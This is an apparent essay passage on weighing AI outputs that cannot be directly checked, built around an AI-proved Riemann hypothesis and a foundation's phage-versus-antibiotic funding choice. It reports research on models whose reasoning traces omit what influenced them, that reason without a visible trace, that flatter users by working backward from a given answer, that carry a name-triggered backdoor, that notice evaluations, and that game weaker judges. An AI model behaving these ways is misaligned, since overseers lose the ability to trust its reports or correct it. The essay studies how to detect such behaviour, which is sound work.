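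The comparison with excluding a confession from a trial fails when nobody has done anything wrong. If the only worry about a model is that it may be mistaken, a perfect check is enough, and nobody needs to reach the answer another way. Another difference is that mathematicians cannot unlearn that a theorem is true, whereas a judge can keep a jury from hearing a confession.

### Credit and understanding

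Douglas and colleagues accepted the Yang–Mills proof but complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind it. OpenAI could correct this by adding references, without changing the Lean code or the truth of the theorem. The complaint is about what the company owes to other researchers. It depends on provenance because somebody has to work out which earlier ideas the proof uses, and a proof checker doesn't record them.

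Understanding is harder to classify. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) that AI companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark harms the subject. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. After OpenAI's October release, the Association for Human Mathematics went further and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company (AHM, 2026). OpenAI concedes part of the point in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding.

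The Riemann proof let mathematicians be sure that the hypothesis was true while the readable explanation was still unfinished. Two days after Alpöge's release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with several AI models. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses stated in classical terms, none of which it proves outright.

We can test whether this complaint is about the source by keeping the text the same and changing the author. The same 17 million lines would be just as hard to follow if a person had written them, and a clear explanation from Claude would help readers as much as the same explanation from a professor. So for someone who asks why the hypothesis is true, the lack of an explanation is a defect in the answer, whoever wrote it. Someone who only needs the hypothesis as a step in another proof doesn't need the explanation.

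The medallists' charge against the companies is about the practice of mathematics, which could suffer even if every answer were correct. A doctoral student who spends three years on a problem learns a lot that someone who downloads the solution does not. That may be a good reason for companies to change which problems they work on and how they release results, but it is no reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis or avoid using it.

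## What can be examined when the answer cannot be checked?

A proof checker cannot determine which research deserves money. Suppose a foundation wants to reduce deaths from drug-resistant infections and can pay for one of two ten-year programs. One would search soil bacteria for new antibiotics, and the other would develop phages, viruses that kill bacteria. The foundation's experts slightly favor the soil program, giving phages a 40 percent chance of being the better choice. A model reads 4,000 papers and recommends phages.

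Nobody will know for years which program was better. The foundation may never find out, because if it funds only the phage program, it won't see what the soil program would have discovered. It can look up the studies the model cites, which should expose any invented sources or misread numbers. But the recommendation also depends on a judgment about what those studies show together, and that is much harder to check.

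### The reasoning trace as testimony

The model's trace includes the claim that bacteria usually become resistant to a new antibiotic within years, while researchers can replace a phage when bacteria adapt to it. The trace is an account of how the model reached its view, and the foundation has to decide whether to believe that account, much as a jury decides whether to believe a witness.

Anthropic tested such statements in 2025, in work that *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes and extends. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions from two tests, MMLU (many academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science), with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. There were six kinds of hint, including an expert's supposed opinion, a visual pattern that marked the answer, and a note that presented the answer as improperly obtained. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the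 hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the trace reported this influence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. The traces that left out the hint's influence were longer than those that reported it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

These rates make a clean trace weak evidence. Suppose an improper cue, such as a wish to please the person asking, decides 20 percent of a model's recommendations, and its traces admit this a quarter of the time. Among the traces that admit nothing, the share of recommendations that depend on the cue is still

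(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 16 percent.

Reading the trace and finding nothing wrong has lowered the risk only from 20 to 16 percent.

Both models are old, and others do better. Young gave 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint to 12 open models. The rate of admission ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for a later DeepSeek model. At 89.9 percent, a clean trace would lower the 20 percent risk to about 2.5 percent. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. By a keyword count, admissions appeared in about 87 percent of the traces but only 29 percent of the final answers. The foundation should therefore read the trace rather than rely on the summary at the end.

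The figures depend partly on how the answers are classified. Young reports that three methods gave rates up to 13 percentage points apart for the same answers. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An expert's opinion might lead a model to consider one answer first, and the model might then find good reasons for it and report them accurately. That trace would be incomplete, but calling it false seems too harsh. The foundation still has reason to care about the omission, because it wants to know whether the model would have recommended phages without the hint.

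In one part of Anthropic's work, models that learned to exploit the hints through reinforcement learning mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time. This is more worrying because such a habit is likely to affect many answers.

The foundation can run its own version of the hint test. Suppose its request mentioned that the director has a doctorate in phage biology. Because the answers vary, someone can submit the request 20 times with that sentence and 20 times without it. If the model recommends phages 18 times with the sentence and 9 times without it, the director's background is influencing the recommendation, whatever appears in the trace. The test doesn't require knowing which program is better, but somebody has to think of the right detail to change.

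### Reasoning that never gets written down

A reasoning trace is most informative when the problem is hard enough that the model would usually fail without writing out its work, because the important steps then tend to appear in the text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading traces can reveal misbehavior far better than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and other organizations, warned that this advantage might not last.

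By late 2026, what people could examine was shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute measured the difficulty of the math problems that models could solve without writing out their working. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was an estimated 6 minutes. The Institute's report on this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

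OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, helps explain the change. The researchers found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing out their steps. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 is like choosing among eight equally likely pieces. The first stage of training is meant to lower perplexity, so ordinary progress also increases how much reasoning a model can do without showing it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence for the connection and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures.

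Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can make models better at controlling what their traces contain. They call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this and treated it as good news. The Institute's later tests found that newer models were better at leaving something out when told to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Rewarding or penalizing what a trace says can also make it less informative.

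Comparing 4,000 papers takes far more than 40 minutes of thought, so much of the work behind the phage recommendation probably had to appear in the trace. The Institute likewise considers monitoring still useful where misbehavior would need long reasoning. But a bias toward the director's field needs hardly any reasoning, so a model could weigh the evidence at length in writing and still decide a close call based on something it never wrote down.

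### Cross-examination

Unlike an absent witness, a model can answer more questions. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) found that asking a model follow-up questions and reading its reasoning about them makes misbehavior easier to detect. The foundation could ask the model which study, if wrong, would most weaken the case for phages.

The foundation's staff may not know what to ask, though. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a solution. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and each tries to persuade a judge who knows less than they do. Suppose the copy arguing for phages cites a trial in which 40 of 50 patients recovered, and its opponent replies that the patients also took antibiotics. The judge can check this by reading the page that describes how the trial worked, without having to understand 4,000 papers. The hope is that a false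 case has a weak point and that the opponent, which is trained to win, will point it out to the judge.

Reading a source may not settle a dispute. The two copies might agree about every trial but disagree about how quickly bacteria will adapt to phages over ten years. A long, tangled argument can also contain an error that neither the opponent nor the judge can find.

The standard comparison for debate is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this is what happens whenever a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. In earlier experiments where the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than with debate. Human judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

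Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on subjects most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three short turns each. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Human judges chose the correct claim 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. With a consultant instead of a debate, their accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent, which is no real change.

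This is encouraging, but debate brought people only a little above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The study's 507 participants were spread over five experiments, so each result comes from a fairly small group. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but chance could easily have produced that increase, from 51 to 58 percent. Giving some judges' votes more weight than others worked best, raising accuracy from 46 to 65 percent.

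AI judges had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent in one setting. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that could be chance. In panels of similar judges who discussed the question, a minority with the right answer switched more often than a minority with the wrong answer. The reverse happened in panels with more varied judges. So the wrong side may be more persuasive, at least in some conditions.

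*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such uneven results. In its version of debate, one model proposes an answer to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right answers as before.

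The successful combinations differed from the rest in having a critic that was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other two, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken and tended just to report that the critic disagreed. Elasky and colleagues accept that five combinations are too few to establish a rule.

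They also found that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable to a single independent critique. This suggests that the foundation could fairly cheaply have another capable model write the best objections to phages and then have a person check them. But the tasks in the experiment had answers that a computer could verify, and the critic's advantage may be smaller on a question that experts can't settle.

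Debate may help here. Earlier studies, which both papers review, found clearer gains when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and smaller or no gains when the judge had all the material. The foundation's staff could in theory read all 4,000 papers, but in practice they are closer to the judge who can't see the text.

### Arguments that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also train a model to write explanations that a less capable checker can verify. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with grade-school math problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" one to write wrong solutions that would fool it. Then they retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

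Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. This is evidence that solutions that are clear to a small model can also be clear to people. But people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same process also produced more convincing mistakes.

The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could tell the two provers what to aim for. Nobody could label an argument for phages as helpful or sneaky. A developer would have to train the model on problems with known answers and hope that it still argued honestly about the others. Elasky and colleagues note that this kind of training aims at reasoning that people can follow, which is different from aiming at a true conclusion.

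Recent studies have also used debate for training. According to Carro and colleagues' review, one group found in 2026 that training with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at math, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Another group, led by Zachary Kenton, found the first evidence that training with debate produces less reward hacking than the usual method, in which an AI model scores each answer alone. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to stop debaters from exploiting the judge.

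### Was the answer produced for the usual reasons?

All of these methods rely on what models write. In 2022, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, proposed looking for evidence inside the model instead. In his example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts whether a camera will show it in place. Normally the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. Then the AI proposes a plan after which the camera will show a diamond because someone has put a picture in front of the lens. The AI makes the same correct prediction in both cases, but for a different reason.

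Christiano's idea, called mechanistic anomaly detection, is to notice the change. Applied to the foundation, it would work like this:

1. Collect comparisons of research programs for which people have good grounds to trust the model's answers.
2. Find an explanation of how the model's internal activity leads to those answers.
3. Ask whether the same explanation accounts for the phage recommendation.
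4. If it doesn't, treat the recommendation as suspect.

A computer only has to detect that this answer came about differently, so nobody has to know which program is better or even understand the explanation in words.

A crude version measures how unusual the internal activity is. Suppose researchers can read two signals inside the model, one for the strength of the evidence (e) and one for its confidence (c). Both have an average of 0 and typically vary by about 1 either way, and they normally rise and fall together, with a correlation ρ of 0.9. A standard measure of how unusual a pair of values is, known as the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

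d² = (e² − 2ρec + c²) / (1 − ρ²).

For strong evidence and high confidence (e = 1, c = 1), d² is about 1. For weak evidence and high confidence (e = −1, c = 1), it is 20, even though neither value is unusual on its own. If the signals follow a bell curve, about one normal case in 22,000 would reach 20. A detector that uses d² could flag a confident recommendation that the usual evidence doesn't support.

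Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Given one untruthful case and one normal case, a detector that had seen only normal cases ranked the untruthful one as more unusual about 95 percent of the time. The researchers also trained probes, simple formulas that extract an answer from a model's internal activity, and these often gave the right answer even when the model's output was wrong. The probes recovered 89 percent of the difference that the name made, but only 75 percent on questions harder than those used to train them, which are the questions where people would need the probes.

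A model that changes its behavior at the name "Bob" is unusually easy to detect. In other cases, a new question may require new reasoning, and the detector will then flag a good answer. Missing an answer given for a bad reason is worse. If the model has always recommended whatever it expects reviewers to like, a recommendation made to please the director will look normal to the detector. The method depends on trusted examples in which the model answered for good reasons, and correct answers don't guarantee good reasons.

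Nobody can yet fully explain a large model's behavior, as the second step requires. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced parts of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. They asked it for a calculation that it couldn't do internally and mentioned that the user had got 4. Its written working looked like a normal calculation, but the model had started from the 4 and worked backward to an intermediate number that would lead to it. The foundation would like to know this kind of thing, but the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

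Internal evidence is currently better at raising suspicion than at removing it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI judges that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical essay on OpenAI's model, says that the company had no promising backup plan for when reasoning traces stop being useful, although OpenAI was investing more in other methods.

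### Similar questions with known answers

The foundation can also find out how often the model is right about comparable choices. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the claims it rates at 80 percent turn out to be true. Young mentions earlier research in which language models could predict quite well whether they would answer a question correctly, so asking the model for a probability is worthwhile, but the number it gives needs testing.

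Suppose the model gives 80 percent confidence to its answer about phages. The foundation finds 200 past comparisons of research programs for which the model gives the same confidence, and the model's answer is correct in 140 of them, or 70 percent. The foundation should then treat the model's 80 percent as 70 percent. With 200 comparisons, the true figure could plausibly be from about 64 to 76 percent.

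The model's record on past comparisons is the most useful evidence if those comparisons resemble the new one, but that is hard to arrange. The model may have read about the results of old programs during training, so it could be remembering them. Using only programs that reported results after its training avoids this, but most of those will be short, and the foundation is planning for ten years. We also can't know which of two programs was better unless someone funded both. Funders are more likely to fund both when both look promising, so the known cases may be unusually close calls.

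Questions with known answers can also look like a test. 凤凰网 reports that in 96 percent of runs in one of the Institute's pre-release evaluations, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This doesn't show that it answered differently, but it makes good calibration on old questions weaker evidence about a request that plainly concerns real money.

### Exclude, discount or admit?

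A court often refuses to hear a statement if it can't question the source. The four dangers behind this hearsay rule also apply to the phage recommendation. The model may have misread the papers or mixed them up with other training material. Its trace may not give its real reasons. It may also have used "better" in a different sense, such as more publications, when the foundation meant fewer deaths. Staff can reduce most of these dangers by checking a sample of the papers and asking the model to define "better", but the trace may still not give the real reasons.

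Courts exclude untested statements partly because jurors may give them too much weight and have no way to work out the right amount. The foundation has a rough way, if it has tested the model on past comparisons. Its experts started at 40 percent for phages. If the model is right with probability r whichever program is better, and its mistakes are independent of the experts', the new probability is

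P(phages better) = 0.4r / (0.4r + 0.6(1 − r)).

| How often the model is right about such choices | Chance that phages are better |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 61% |
| 80% | 73% |

Excluding the recommendation amounts to using the top row. If the model is really right 70 percent of the time, the foundation will fund the soil program with a 39 percent chance of being right, when following the model would have given it 61 percent. If the foundation believes the 70 percent figure but the model's true accuracy is 55 percent, the chance that phages are better is only 45 percent, and following the model lowers the chance of a good choice from 55 percent to 45. If the two errors are equally likely, refusing a useful answer does more harm than relying on a poor one, which favors discounting the recommendation over excluding it.

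The result changes when one mistake does more harm than the other. Suppose that wrongly choosing phages would do three times as much harm as wrongly rejecting them, perhaps because the foundation would have to break up a soil laboratory that took decades to build. Phages are then worth choosing only if their chance of being better is above 75 percent, and even a model that is right 80 percent of the time would not be enough.

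Persuasive wrong answers make people worse at judging how much to discount a model's recommendations. Suppose reviewers find 90 percent of an ordinary model's right recommendations convincing, and 60 percent of its wrong ones. A reviewer who starts out 50 percent confident that a recommendation is right, and then finds it convincing, should become 60 percent confident. Training that makes the model more persuasive might raise those rates to 95 and 90 percent. Being convinced should then raise the reviewer's confidence only to 51 percent, although the argument will feel stronger than before. The foundation should therefore base its discount on the model's record and on tests such as deleting the sentence about the director, and give little weight to how good the case sounds.

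An assessment should also avoid counting the same reassurance several times. If a sensible trace, a win in debate and normal internal activity each doubled the odds that an answer is correct, and were independent, they would raise a 50 percent chance to 89 percent. If all three reflect only the model's fluency in argument, they justify no more than 67 percent. The model and the experts may also have relied on the same misleading trial, in which case the table gives the model too much credit.

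Without a supporting record, it is hard to defend giving the answer full weight, as if the model's stated 80 percent were reliable. Excluding the answer makes sense when there is no such record and a mistake would be serious or permanent. The case for exclusion is also stronger when many people will use the answer. If 50 foundations ask the same model, they may all abandon soil research because of one error, whereas 50 groups of experts would probably make different mistakes.

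An answer that gets no weight as evidence can still be useful as a lead, just as police may follow up a tip that a court would not admit. The model may point to a trial that the experts had missed, which they can then judge. The foundation can also pay for a small one-year pilot of each program before it commits the rest of the money. The pilots would provide some evidence that doesn't come from the model, though they wouldn't settle which program is better over ten years.

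A developer deciding whether to train on the recommendation has more reason to leave it out. As Elasky and colleagues point out, rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that bad reasoning is acceptable, while failing to reward a right one only withholds some encouragement. Suppose 60 of 100 recommendations are right, and a judge accepts 54 of those along with 16 of the 40 wrong ones. Nearly a quarter of the rewards then go to wrong answers. A critic that cut the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points, the best result in their experiments, would reduce the 16 to 12, but wrong answers would still receive 18 percent of the rewards. However, a model trained without such questions may remain weaker at the long-term judgments people most want help with.
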